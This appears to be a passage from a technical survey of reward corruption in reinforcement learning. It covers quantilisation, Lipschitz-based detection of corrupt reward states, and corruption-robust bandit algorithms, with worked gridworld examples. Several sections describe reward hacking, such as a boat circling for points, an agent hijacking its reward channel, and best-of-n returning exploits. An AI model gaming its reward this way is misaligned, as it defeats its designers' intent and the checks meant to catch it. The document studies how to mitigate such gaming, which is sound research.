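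The results with one goal tile are puzzling. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so each should produce the same list of two tiles and an average of 0.45. The standard error over 100 runs is about 0.045, so chance could plausibly explain 0.378, but not 0.133 or 0.049. The 0.049 is also below the 0.4 that the proof guarantees when δ is 0.8 and one of two listed states is corrupt. Everitt and colleagues do not explain this. The agents in those runs cannot have drawn evenly from the two tiles, perhaps because some had not found the goal tile or because the program differed from the published rule. The experiment supports quantilisation where good tiles outnumber the corrupt one, but provides little evidence about cases with one of each.

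### Where the assumption fits

The assumption suits tasks with many good outcomes and few that only appear good. Everitt and colleagues speculate that the boat race is such a task. Going in circles scored only about 20 percent more than winning, so an agent that accepted about 20 percent less observed reward could choose from a large range of winning policies. An agent that can hijack its own reward channel is a harder case, since the hijacked reading may be much higher than any accurate one. But hijacking may take a rare and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case few of the candidate policies would do it.

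Sparse rewards make the assumption much less useful. If a maze has one exit and one corrupt tile, even a perfect quantilising agent chooses the exit at most half the time. If the exit is worth 0.7 and the threshold is 0.8, only the corrupt tile meets the threshold, and the agent goes there every time.

Errors that cover a region are another problem, because the bound depends on the share of states that are corrupt. Suppose the designers divide each of the 25 tiles into 100 smaller ones. If the error affects a single point, only one state in 2,500 is corrupt and the bound falls from 0.36 to 0.04. If it affects the whole original tile, 100 states are corrupt and the bound stays at 0.36. The boat's lagoon and the robot's shower are both regions, so a finer map would not help. Everitt and colleagues also leave open what to do when there are infinitely many states, which the agent cannot all visit,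 or when the agent's actions change which states are corrupt.

### Attempts to make quantilisation practical

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested Taylor's original version, which ranks human demonstrations by their proxy reward and imitates only those in a top fraction, on three simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right rather than for reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, it rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

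In all three tasks, the quantilising agents earned more true reward than an agent trained to maximise the proxy. They did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, when they imitated the top 1 percent, and somewhat worse in the other two. Much of their advantage over the maximiser may therefore come simply from imitating people. Carey's guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can understate performance. Only Video Pinball meets this condition, and quantilisation did not beat imitation there.

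The amount of computation needed depends on the assumption. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a version of quantilisation that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, extends this from approximate to exact solutions. But this version assumes that an unknown penalty is small on average under a reference distribution, such as the choices people make, and it doesn't limit the number of corrupt states.

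A rough quantiliser is easy to build for language models. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggest sampling many answers, scoring them and returning one at random from the top few percent, though one commenter expects this to perform too poorly in practice. Best-of-n, a more common method, returns the answer with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the chance that best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces the exploit and on the number of draws. If one answer in 1,000 gets the top score through an error, best-of-n returns such an answer about 1 percent of the time with ten draws and 63 percent of the time with 1,000. A random pick from the top 100 of those 1,000 would return one only about 1 percent of the time.

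Recent work has mostly softened best-of-n instead of using a strict quantile. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) studies a version that chooses among the n answers by softmax. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward from plain best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, for example by rising and then falling. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this turning point, but it needs a set of answers with known true scores, which an agent that sees only R-hat does not have.

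*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested the softmax version on robot-control models, with 75 candidate actions at a time. No single setting was best for both safe task completion and avoiding violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) replaces random choice with pessimism about the scores.

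None of these methods uses a limit on the number of corrupt states, so their results are only indirect evidence about the 2017 agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that researchers had not yet tested most of the methods it reviews for reducing specification gaming in frontier AI systems. It calls for more experiments on how these methods trade performance for safety and whether they can be made competitive.

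## Assuming smooth true rewards and isolated errors

A quantilising agent hedges because it never learns which readings are false. It would have less need to hedge if it could identify the corrupt states from the readings, which is possible if true rewards change gradually from state to state while errors appear as sudden jumps. Mancuso and colleagues turned this idea into a method that finds every corrupt state from the readings alone, without knowing beforehand how many there are. The method requires someone to supply a distance between states, and the true reward must be as smooth as that distance implies.

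### What makes corruption spiky

Call a state sound if it is not corrupt. Two states violate the Lipschitz condition when their readings differ by more than the distance d between them. Mancuso and colleagues measure how badly a state s fits a set of states V in two ways, by counting the violations and by adding up their sizes:

number of violations = how many states s' in V have |R-hat(s) − R-hat(s')| > d(s, s')

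total violation = sum over s' in V of max(0, |R-hat(s) − R-hat(s')| − d(s, s'))

The paper prints "min" instead of "max" in the total, which must be a mistake. With the minimum, a violation would add nothing, and two distant states with similar readings would add a negative number.

Either measure can serve as a state's violation score. A Spiky CRMDP then meets three conditions:

- The true rewards of all states satisfy the Lipschitz condition (smoothness).
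- Every corrupt state violates the condition with at least one sound state (visibility).
- Every corrupt state has a higher violation score, measured against the whole state space, than every sound state (ranking).

The three-cell gridworld with the stuck sensor meets all of them. Its readings are 3, 2 and 9. Cell 3 violates the condition with cell 2 by 6 and with cell 1 by 4, for a total of 10 across two violations. Cells 1 and 2 have one violation each, with totals of 4 and 6. Identifying cell 3 as corrupt previously required a separate assumption that at most one cell was corrupt, which the ranking condition replaces here. If the 9 were accurate and the other two readings were far too low, the two corrupt cells would have lower scores than the sound one.

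### The detection algorithm

The algorithm takes the readings and the distances, and builds a list of suspects.

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Calculate every state's violation score against all states, and sort the states from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Take the next state in this order and calculate its score again, leaving out the states already on the list.
4. If the new score is above zero, add the state to the list.
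5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no states remain, then return the list.

Proposition 1 in the paper is that the list contains exactly the corrupt states. The ranking condition ensures that the algorithm reaches all the corrupt states before any sound one, so no sound state is on the list when it reaches a corrupt state. Visibility means that the corrupt state violates the condition with some sound state, so its new score is above zero and the algorithm adds it.

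Once the algorithm has passed the last corrupt state, only sound states remain off the list. Their readings are their true rewards, which satisfy the Lipschitz condition by the smoothness assumption. Each of these states therefore has a new score of zero, and the algorithm adds none of them to the list.

Since the algorithm uses only readings and distances, two Spiky CRMDPs that match on both must have the same corrupt states. They can differ only in the true rewards of those states. This is how the assumption avoids the No Free Lunch theorem. A world and its mirror produce the same readings, but a state that is sound in one is corrupt in the other unless its true reward is exactly one half. So at most one of the two worlds can be spiky, unless every sound state has a true reward of one half.

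The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of states. A grid of 25 cells needs 300 comparisons, which is trivial, but a million states need about 500 billion.

### Two corrupt corners

Mancuso and colleagues test the method on Corners, a five-by-five grid. The distance between two cells is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them (the Manhattan distance). The readings below are shown with the grid turned so that the agent starts at the top left.

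| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 5 | 11 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The two readings of 11 are false, and both corners are worth 6. The genuine goal is the 10 at the bottom right.

The top-right corner reads 11, and the other four cells in its row read 6, which is 5 less. These cells are one to four steps from the corner, so they violate the condition by 4, 3, 2 and 1. Four cells in lower rows also violate it: the 7 directly below the corner (by 3), the 8 below that (by 1), and the 7s in columns 4 and 3 of row 2 (by 2 and 1). The corner therefore has 8 violations, totalling 17. The bottom-left corner has the same scores by symmetry, and the two corners do not violate the condition with each other because they have the same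 reading.

Among the sound cells, only the starting cell violates the condition with both corners, so it has two violations. Fourteen others have one and eight have none. The highest total of any sound cell is 4, for the cells next to a corrupt corner along the top row and the left column. The corners rank first by a wide margin on both measures. The algorithm lists one corner, then the other, and then finds no violations among the remaining cells.

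The order matters. A cruder rule that distrusted every state with a violation would discard 17 of the 25 readings, 15 of them accurate.

### How isolated an error has to be

Despite the word "spiky", the conditions allow some errors that cover a region rather than a single state. Suppose a long row of cells has a true reward of 0, but a faulty stretch of w neighbouring cells in the middle reads 10. For w up to 9, each faulty cell violates the condition with 19 − w sound cells, while the sound cell at the edge of the stretch violates it with all w faulty ones. Since 19 − w is then more than w, the faulty cells rank higher and the algorithm finds the whole stretch. At w = 10 the scores tie, and beyond that some sound cells rank above faulty ones.

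The result depends on how wide the faulty region is compared with the jump in reward at its edge. The rest of the row could be ten times as long without changing the result, whereas the guarantee for a quantilising agent depends on the share of all states that are corrupt. The shower in the household robot example could fit this pattern, since it is a small area where the reward reading jumps to the maximum. If a fault affected most of the house, the few rooms with correct readings would look like the spikes.

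### What a corrupt state could be worth

Detection shows which readings to discard. The sound readings then limit what each corrupt state s can be worth, because its true reward must satisfy the Lipschitz condition with every sound state s':

lower bound = the largest value of R-hat(s') − d(s, s')

upper bound = the smallest value of R-hat(s') + d(s, s')

The 7 directly below the top-right corner gives the corner a lower bound of 7 − 1 = 6, and the 6 to its left gives an upper bound of 6 + 1 = 7. No other sound cell tightens either bound. The corner's true reward is therefore between 6 and 7, and it happens to be 6.

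The two bounds differ by at most twice the distance to the nearest sound state, so an isolated error leaves little uncertainty about the true reward. Deep inside a large faulty region, the bounds constrain it much less.

An agent can act on this by keeping the sound readings and giving each corrupt state its lower bound. Call these the substitute rewards, and let g be the widest gap between the two bounds at any corrupt state. The truly best policy earns at most g more per step in true reward than in substitute reward. The policy that is best for the substitute rewards earns at least as much true reward as substitute reward. Together these give

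regret over t steps ≤ g × t

Designers can calculate g only after the agent has gathered the readings and identified the corrupt states. Mancuso and colleagues prove an after-the-fact bound of this kind in Proposition 2 and call it "not particularly useful as a theoretical result". In an unfavourable environment, g may be as large as the whole range of rewards, and then the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is useful in practice because it indicates where asking a supervisor for the true reward would help most.

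Proposition 3, however, shows that an agent using the substitute rewards has zero regret if some optimal policy never enters a corrupt state. That policy earns the same under the substitute rewards as under the true ones, because the two differ only in corrupt states. The substitute rewards never exceed the true rewards, so no policy earns more under the substitute rewards than under the true ones. The policy that earns the most under the substitute rewards must therefore earn at least as much true reward as the optimal one.

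Corners meets this condition, because the best route runs from the start to the 10 and avoids both corrupt corners. Proposition 2 bounds the regret there at 1 per step, but the actual regret is 0. An agent that picked at random among the six cells with readings of 9 or more would settle in a corrupt corner a third of the time, and its average reward once settled would be about 8.2 instead of 10. When the smoothness assumption is true, it helps the agent considerably more than a limit on the number of corrupt states does.

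### Detecting errors while exploring

The proof assumes that the agent has a reading from every state before it starts, but usually it has to learn as it goes. In the online version, the agent collects experience, runs the detection on the states it has visited so far, and replaces the reward of each listed state with its lower bound. It then passes the resulting rewards to an unmodified, ordinary learning method.

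The original ranking condition is no longer enough, because it compares scores across the whole state space and the agent has seen only part of it. Mancuso and colleagues therefore use a stronger version that also requires the corrupt states to stand out among the states the agent has visited.

Whether they do can depend on the agent's route. Suppose the agent in Corners walks along the top row from the start to the far corner. After four steps it has seen four cells that read 6 and the corner, which reads 11. The corner has four violations and the other cells have one each, so the algorithm finds the corner at once. The lower bound from these cells is 5, and it rises to 6 when the agent visits the cell below the corner.

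Suppose the agent had instead started next to the corner and stepped straight into it. It would have readings of 6 and 11, with one violation each, so it could not tell which was false. It might discard the accurate 6 and replace it with 11 − 1 = 10. Further visits would break the tie, but until then the agent would learn from a reward that its own correction had made less accurate.

### The PPO experiments

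Mancuso and colleagues tested the online version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. When trained on the corrupt readings in Corners, PPO reached an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. With detection, it reached a true return of 64, the same as a baseline trained on the true rewards.

These numbers are consistent with episodes of eight steps. The misled agent walks along an edge through three cells that read 6, then spends five steps in the corner, which reads 11, for an observed return of 3 × 6 + 5 × 11 = 73. Its true reward is 6 at every step, so its true return is 48. The best route passes through cells worth 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, for a total of 64. The agent therefore loses a quarter of the achievable return by trusting the readings.

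Detection made learning slower. PPO needed 1.81 times as many episodes as the clean baseline in one experiment and 2.08 times as many in the other. This is plausibly because the substitute rewards change while the agent is still exploring the grid, so it has to unlearn some of what it learned early on.

The other grid, OnTheWay, has corrupt cells on the way to the goal. Its figure appears to contain an error. Two inner cells have a printed true reward of 6, but under the smoothness rule, the sound cells around them give both a lower and an upper bound of 8. If the 6 is only a drawing error, it does not affect the results. If the program also used 6, the grid was not a Spiky CRMDP and the paper's guarantees did not cover it. With a value of 8, the grid shows a useful case in which the agent recovers the exact reward of those two cells and loses nothing by passing through them.

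Both grids are tiny and were designed to suit the method. The experiments show that the method can run alongside a standard learning algorithm and reaches the best policy when its assumptions hold. They provide no evidence that the rewards people use in practice meet those assumptions.

### A strong prior

Mancuso and colleagues suggest reading their assumption as a strong Bayesian prior. It gives zero probability to any true reward function that changes too quickly and to any error that looks like the rewards around it. In the remaining cases, the observed rewards always determine which states are corrupt, so the prior's probabilities affect only the estimates of those states' true rewards.

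This is also why the swap that Everitt and colleagues used to prove Theorem 16 no longer works. If the six states of their example are in a row, with a distance of 1/6 between neighbours, the accurate world is smooth, since each state is worth 1/6 more than the one before. In the swapped world, state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 2/6, so the smoothness assumption rules it out, because the reward changes by 4/6 across a distance of 1/6. An agent with this prior can settle in state 6 and have no regret.

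The conclusion depends entirely on the row, which the original example does not have. The agent there can reach any state in one step, so if the designers had measured distance in steps, any two states would be 1 apart. Rewards between 1/6 and 1 never differ by that much, so no reading could violate the condition. The only Spiky CRMDPs would be those with no corruption, and the assumption would amount to trusting every reading. The distance must therefore contain information about rewards that the agent cannot get from the readings.

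### A gradual error and a lone goal

The method can miss a false reading or discard an accurate one. A row of seven cells, with distance measured in steps, illustrates the first failure.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, R | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Observed reward, R-hat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

From cell 4 onwards, the error grows by 1 with each step. Neighbouring readings never differ by more than 1, so no pair of cells violates the condition, and the algorithm returns an empty list. The agent goes to cell 7, where the sensor reads 4 but the true reward is 0, and its regret is 2 per step for as long as it stays. A longer row could make the false reading arbitrarily high without producing a violation. The true reward is smooth, but the visibility condition fails. The agent cannot detect this because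 the readings are identical to those of an accurate sensor in a world with a better goal on the right.

A camera that increasingly overestimates cleanliness as the light fades would produce this kind of error, as would any proxy that gradually diverges from what the designers intended.

The opposite failure can occur in a row of cells that are all worth 0 except for one goal worth 10, even with an accurate sensor everywhere. The goal violates the condition with every cell fewer than ten steps away, and each of those cells violates it only with the goal. The algorithm therefore lists the goal as corrupt and replaces its reward with the lower bound, which is 0 − 1 = −1. The agent then treats the goal as the worst cell in the row, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have had no difficulty learning to earn 10 per step there.

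Here the true reward isn't smooth, so the method's first condition is false. The agent would see the same readings if the goal were worthless and the sensor there were stuck at 10, so its conclusion about the goal comes from the prior.

Rewards that are zero except at a goal are common because they are easy to write and define success clearly. To use the method, designers would have to write a reward that rises gradually towards the goal, as in Corners. That takes more judgement, and a badly chosen slope is itself a gradual error, which the method cannot detect.

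### Where the distance comes from

Much of the theory of smooth rewards takes the distance as given. *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses smoothness to decide how finely to divide a large state space, says that learning or picking the distance is important in practice but beyond its scope. It also notes that the difference between the optimal values of two state-action pairs is in principle always a perfect distance, but using it requires knowing those values. Corrupt rewards raise the same problem. The ideal distance between two states is the difference between their true rewards, but if that were known, there would be little need to detect corruption.

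Designers must therefore choose a distance, and its scale matters as much as its shape. In Corners, each step counts as a distance of 1. If it counted as less, neighbouring states with accurate rewards of 7 and 8 would violate the condition, and the algorithm would discard them. The same would happen if someone doubled all the rewards without doubling the distances.

Too large a scale is less harmful at first. If each step counted as 2, each corrupt corner would still violate the condition with three sound cells, and no sound cell would have more than one violation. Detection would still work, but the bounds on the corner's true reward would widen from 6 and 7 to 5 and 8. At 4, the corner and one of its neighbours would have one violation each, and the ranking condition would fail. At 5 or above, the false reading would violate nothing. Detection in Corners works at any scale from 1 to just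 under 4, so a designer who is unsure should choose a distance somewhat larger than seems necessary.

Measurements can help with the scale. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) relies on a Lipschitz assumption for image-generating models and checks it. Across many runs of the image generator SD-Turbo, the paper divides differences in reward by distances in the model's latent space, its internal coordinates for images. The largest ratio for each reward function was between about 0.0018 and 0.0025, and the average was 8 to 14 times smaller.

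A check like this is better than a guess, but it can still miss corruption. It uses observed rewards, so a false spike in the sample would raise the largest ratio and make the chosen distance too permissive. And if the largest ratio is about ten times the average, a distance scaled to allow it will also allow errors several times as large as a typical change in reward.

Another option is to learn the distance. Researchers often use a bisimulation metric, which puts two states close together if they give similar rewards and lead to similar next states. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) points out that when rewards are sparse, all the distances can shrink to zero if every state the agent has seen gives the same reward. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) analyses the same problem and proposes a version of the metric that avoids it.

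A more basic objection to using a bisimulation metric to detect corruption is that the metric itself depends on rewards. It usually adds the difference between two states' immediate rewards to a term for where the states lead. If an agent learned the metric from corrupt readings, a state with a false reading of 11 would be at least 5 away from a neighbour that reads 6. The readings could then never violate the Lipschitz condition, however wrong they were, because the distance between two states would already include the difference between their readings.

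A distance learned from movement alone avoids this. *Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) defines the successor distance, which reflects how hard it is to get from one state to another. As *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) explains, the distance from x to y under a given policy is

d(x, y) = log(probability of reaching y from y) − log(probability of reaching y from x)

If an agent in x is half as likely to reach y as an agent already in y, the distance is log 2, or about 0.69. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, even when actions have random outcomes. The distance from x to y may differ from the distance back, for example on a slope that is easier to descend than to climb, but taking the larger of the two makes the distance symmetric, as the Lipschitz condition requires. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* uses the successor distance to measure similarity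 between states, and rewards an agent for reaching states unlike those it has already visited in the episode.

This formula does not use corrupt rewards, though they can influence the policy that generates the data. However, states that are close in time can have very different true rewards. A single step can take a robot off a ledge, where the true reward falls sharply, and the algorithm might then list the accurate reading at the bottom as corrupt. Designers would also still have to decide how much difference in reward to allow per unit of this distance.

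A language model might contribute knowledge of the task that rewards and movement don't provide. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write code that calculates additional features of each state. In a maze task, for instance, the original state contains the coordinates of the agent and the target, and the language model adds the distance between them. The system briefly trains an agent with each of several candidate sets of features, measures how sharply the reward changes with each feature, then gives the results to the language model and asks for improved code. Agents trained with the final features collected 29 percent more reward on average than the best existing methods in one group of simulated robot tasks, and had 30 percent higher success rates in another.

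This comes close to designing a distance under which rewards are smooth, but Wang and colleagues take the observed reward as correct. Their procedure favours features that make the observed rewards look smooth, so with a corrupt reward it could favour a feature such as distance from the faulty shower. When most rewards are zero, they compare the features with the discounted return of the whole episode instead. That change would not distinguish the lone goal from a broken sensor, because both produce the same observed returns.

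None of these methods was designed to detect corrupt rewards, so they provide only parts of a solution. Designers could fit a distance on states whose true rewards they have verified, then apply it to the other states. This would be reliable only if true rewards varied in the same way across the unverified states as across the verified ones.

Other work uses smoothness for different purposes. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (Kang, Hsieh and Lee, 2023) combines smooth rewards with noisy samples and a limit on the total corruption. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers a language model's training towards parameters where small changes have little effect on the training objective. This method does not assume anything about how the true reward varies across states, because the smoothness it encourages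 is in the model's parameters.

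## Assuming a bounded total of error

Smoothness does not protect against an error that grows gradually from one state to the next. Another assumption allows errors of any shape in any state but limits their total. Excluding ordinary noise, the sizes of the errors in all the rewards the agent observes during the run add up to at most C, the corruption budget.

### Why a finite total does limited harm

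Most of this work starts with bandits, which are decision problems with a single state. In each round the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and then faces the same choice again. Researchers call the actions "arms", after slot machines. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns over T rounds than one that always chooses the best arm.

We can treat the three cells of the gridworld as arms with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The sensor on arm 3 sticks at 9 for its first 100 readings and then works correctly, so the total error is 8 × 100 = 800. After n pulls of arm 3, with n above 100, its average reading is 1 + 800/n, which falls to 3 at n = 400. An agent that follows the averages therefore pulls arm 3 about 400 times and loses 2 each time. Its regret is 800, the same as the total error. When an error makes a bad arm look good, the agent keeps pulling that arm and so eventually collects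 enough accurate readings to outweigh the false ones.

An error that makes a good arm look bad can do far more damage. Suppose arm 1 shows a reward of 1 instead of 3 on its first pull, a total error of 2. An agent that tries each arm once sees 1, 2 and 1, settles on arm 2 and loses 1 per round forever. To avoid this, it has to keep returning to arms that look bad, and it has to return more often when the error budget is larger.

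The bound on total error also rules out the mirror worlds of the No Free Lunch theorem in a long run. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the mirror of the gridworld adds an error of 1 on every visit to either end cell, so a bound of 100 allows only 100 such visits.

Guarantees of this kind must hold for the worst pattern of errors, so researchers model the errors as chosen by an adversary, even when nobody intends them. A weak adversary sets the error on every arm before the agent chooses, and the largest of those errors in each round counts toward its budget. A strong adversary sees the agent's choice before setting the error, so it can save its budget for the rounds where an error does the most harm.

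### Smooth rewards and wider error bars

In a Lipschitz bandit, the arms form a continuum, such as all possible prices for a product, and their average rewards satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Kang and colleagues add a corruption budget. Errors in their setting don't have to stand out from their surroundings, as they do in spiky corruption.

Their Robust Zooming algorithm keeps a list of active arms. For each arm x it records the number of pulls n(x), the average reading and a confidence radius r(x), which says how far the average may be from the truth. In each round it does the following:

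1. If an active arm's average is so far below another's that their radii cannot explain the gap, it removes the worse arm and all arms within that arm's radius.
2. If some remaining arm lies outside the radius of every active arm, it activates that arm and pulls it.
3. Otherwise it pulls the active arm with the highest value of average reading plus twice the radius.

The radius is

r(x) = √((4 ln T + 2 ln(2/δ)) / n(x)) + C/n(x)

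where δ is here the probability that the guarantee fails. The square root covers ordinary noise. The second term is the algorithm's only defence against corruption, and the reason for it is simple: if the errors in n readings add up to at most C, they can shift the average by at most C/n.

For a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the noise term after 10,000 pulls of one arm is about 0.08. If C is 100, the corruption term is only 0.01 and hardly matters. If C is 10,000, the corruption term is 1, as large as the greatest possible difference between two arms, so the agent has learned nothing reliable from those pulls.

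The regret depends on how many arms are nearly as good as the best one, which the zooming dimension z measures. Take all arms within r of the best and count the balls of radius r/16 needed to cover them. If the count grows like r to the power −z as r shrinks, the zooming dimension is z. A single dial with a sharp peak has z = 0, because the region of good arms shrinks as fast as the balls do. Two dials with a rounded peak have z = 1. Ignoring logarithms, Kang and colleagues prove that

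regret ≤ constant × (T^((z+1)/(z+2)) + C^(1/(z+1)) × T^(z/(z+1)))

With z = 1, this is T^(2/3) + √(CT). Over a million rounds, ignoring the constant, the first term is 10,000. The second term, the regret due to corruption, is also 10,000 when the corruption budget C is 100, and it rises to 100,000 when C is 10,000.

Even an algorithm that knows C cannot improve on the corruption term by more than a constant factor against a strong adversary. To prove this, Kang and colleagues divide the arms into cells of width h. Every arm is worth 0, except in one cell, which contains a peak of height about h. Whenever the agent tries that cell, the adversary lowers the reading to 0, which its budget of C allows about C/h times. The agent sees only zeros, so it has to try every cell about C/h times before it can detect the peak. If the arms are settings of a single dial, the run lasts a million rounds and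 C = 10,000, then h = 0.1 gives ten cells that each need about 100,000 tries. The search takes up the whole run and loses about 0.1 per round, for a total of about 100,000, which matches the upper bound.

### When nobody knows the budget

Designers will rarely know C, and the guarantee no longer holds if they set it too low. If they set it too high, the algorithm explores more than it needs to, because it allows for corruption that isn't there. Kang and colleagues point out that its guarantee is no better when no corruption occurs.

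An algorithm that does very well without corruption is easy to mislead. Kang and colleagues show this with two worlds. In the first, the arms in the left half of the dial reach a reward of 0.25 and those in the right half give 0. In the second, the arms in the right half reach 0.5, but the adversary replaces every reading there with 0. If the algorithm's expected regret in the first world is at most 1,000, it rarely tries the right half, and an adversary with a budget of 4,000 can hide the better arms for the whole run with a probability of at least one half. When they stay hidden, the agent loses at least 248,000 over a million rounds. If the algorithm's regret in the first world were 100, the adversary would need only a tenth of that budget.

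The usual remedy is to run several copies of Robust Zooming with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, about 20 copies for a million rounds, and let a master algorithm learn which copy earns the most reward. The version that needs the least compute keeps one copy for a whole batch of rounds before choosing again. Its bound is much weaker, at about 100,000 instead of 10,000 for two dials with a rounded peak and no corruption. A master algorithm that needs more compute lowers the bound to about 32,000, but this bound holds only on average over runs.

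Robust Multi-layer Elimination (RMEL) works better against a weak adversary. It runs several layers in parallel, each with its own tolerance, and uses a layer with tolerance v in about one round in v. A weak adversary cannot tell which layer will be used, so a layer whose tolerance exceeds C receives very little of the corruption. When such a layer eliminates a region, all the less tolerant layers eliminate it too. Although RMEL isn't given C, its bound without corruption has the same order as that of ordinary zooming.

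Kang and colleagues simulated runs of 50,000 rounds with one dial and 60,000 with two, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. In the attack reported below, the adversary waited until the agent chose an arm within 0.2 of the best, then with probability one half pushed that arm's reward below that of the worst arm. The table gives the final regret.

| Task | Algorithm | C = 0 | C = 3,000 | C = 4,500 |
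|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dial, sharp peak | Ordinary zooming | 367 | 10,884 | 11,154 |
| | RMEL | 512 | 922 | 928 |
| | Batched copies | 461 | 495 | 1,324 |
| Two dials | Ordinary zooming | 3,249 | 8,731 | 9,497 |
| | RMEL | 2,589 | 5,660 | 6,265 |
| | Batched copies | 3,832 | 6,310 | 6,932 |

In the task with a sharp peak, each hit used about 0.5 to 0.7 units of the adversary's budget of 3,000, which allowed hits in roughly a tenth of the rounds. These hits made ordinary zooming lose about 0.2 per round over the whole run. The robust methods lost far less in this task, but with two dials their regret was about two thirds of ordinary zooming's.

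The experiments do not follow the theory exactly. RMEL did well against a strong adversary, although its proof covers only a weak one. The batched version also left out the restarts between batches that its proof uses, because restarting sometimes discarded useful data.

### A model that is slightly wrong everywhere

Another kind of bound limits the error at each point. It arises naturally with Gaussian processes, which are literally priors over reward functions. A Gaussian process treats the rewards of any set of actions as jointly normal, and a kernel function determines how strongly the rewards of two actions correlate. If similar actions have highly correlated rewards, the prior favours smooth reward functions. After the agent observes some rewards, Bayes' rule gives a mean and standard deviation for the reward of every action, including those the agent has never tried.

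The standard regret guarantees assume that the true reward belongs to a class of functions that the kernel defines, with a limit on their complexity. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume only that some function in the class is within ε of the truth at every action. They allow for this by widening the error bars, as Robust Zooming does. Their regret bound, without constants and logarithms, is

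γ√T + εT√γ

Here γ is the information gain, the most that T noisy readings could reveal about a function drawn from the prior. It is small for simple classes: for rewards linear in a few features, it is roughly the number of features times the logarithm of T.

The term εT is unavoidable in general, since an agent that can't detect differences smaller than ε may lose that much in every round. The extra factor √γ comes from fitting, which can magnify errors. Suppose an agent fits a straight line through readings at 0 and 0.1, each wrong by 0.01 but in opposite directions. At 1, the line is wrong by 0.19, nineteen times the error in each reading.

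Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, remove that factor for many kernels by making the agent fit locally. Their algorithm starts with one region and splits it into smaller ones as readings accumulate. Each region has its own fit, so an error in one cannot distort the estimates in another. The bound becomes

√(γT) + εT

| Information gain 100, a million rounds, ε = 0.01 | Learning term | Misspecification term | Total |
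|---|---|---|---|
| Bogunovic and Krause | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Maran and Szepesvári | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The improvement requires that restricting the kernel to a smaller region make the functions in the class simpler at a known rate, and that the basic functions from which the kernel is built stay bounded there. Maran and Szepesvári note that the Matérn kernels, a common family, satisfy both conditions. Without such conditions the factor cannot be removed, because the general problem includes linear bandits, for which other researchers have proved it necessary. The factor matters most for rough functions of many variables, where γ can grow almost as fast as T. The older bound is then useful over a million rounds only if ε is below about 0.001.

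The local algorithm requires ε as an input. Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that does not, and its bound matches that of their first algorithm up to logarithmic factors. It works in episodes that double in length, always tries the action with the most uncertain reward, and eliminates the actions that look clearly worse at the end of each episode. It may eliminate the best action by mistake, but they prove that a nearly optimal one remains. Not knowing ε therefore worsens the bound much less than not knowing C, presumably because a fixed error cannot be timed to do the most harm.

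In these papers the readings are accurate on average and the model is wrong. But Bogunovic and Krause show that one can instead treat the function in the class as the true reward and its difference from the average reading as a fixed error, which changes the regret by at most 2εT. Their theorem therefore also covers an observed reward R-hat that is permanently wrong by up to ε, provided that the true reward R is in the class.

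One could instead treat the same fixed error as an adversary with a budget of C = εT, which is 10,000 in the example. An earlier corruption-robust algorithm would then have a regret bound of C√(γT), or 100 million over a million rounds. The bound for a fixed error is 100,000, so knowing that the error doesn't change lowers the bound by a factor of 1,000. Neither paper reports experiments in its main text.

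### An adversary that waits for rare actions

In a linear bandit, each action has k numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. In the adversarial version, the weights may change from round to round. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) adds a strong adversary who corrupts the observed rewards.

The difficulty comes from how agents estimate the rewards of actions they didn't choose. A standard method divides each reading by the probability of the chosen action, so rare actions count for more. If an action has a probability of one in a thousand, an error of 1 in its reading shifts the estimate by 1,000. A weak adversary has to use up part of its total error before the agent chooses, and the agent will probably choose something else, so the average shift is only 1. A strong adversary can wait until the agent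 chooses the rare action and then add the error, which causes the full shift of 1,000.

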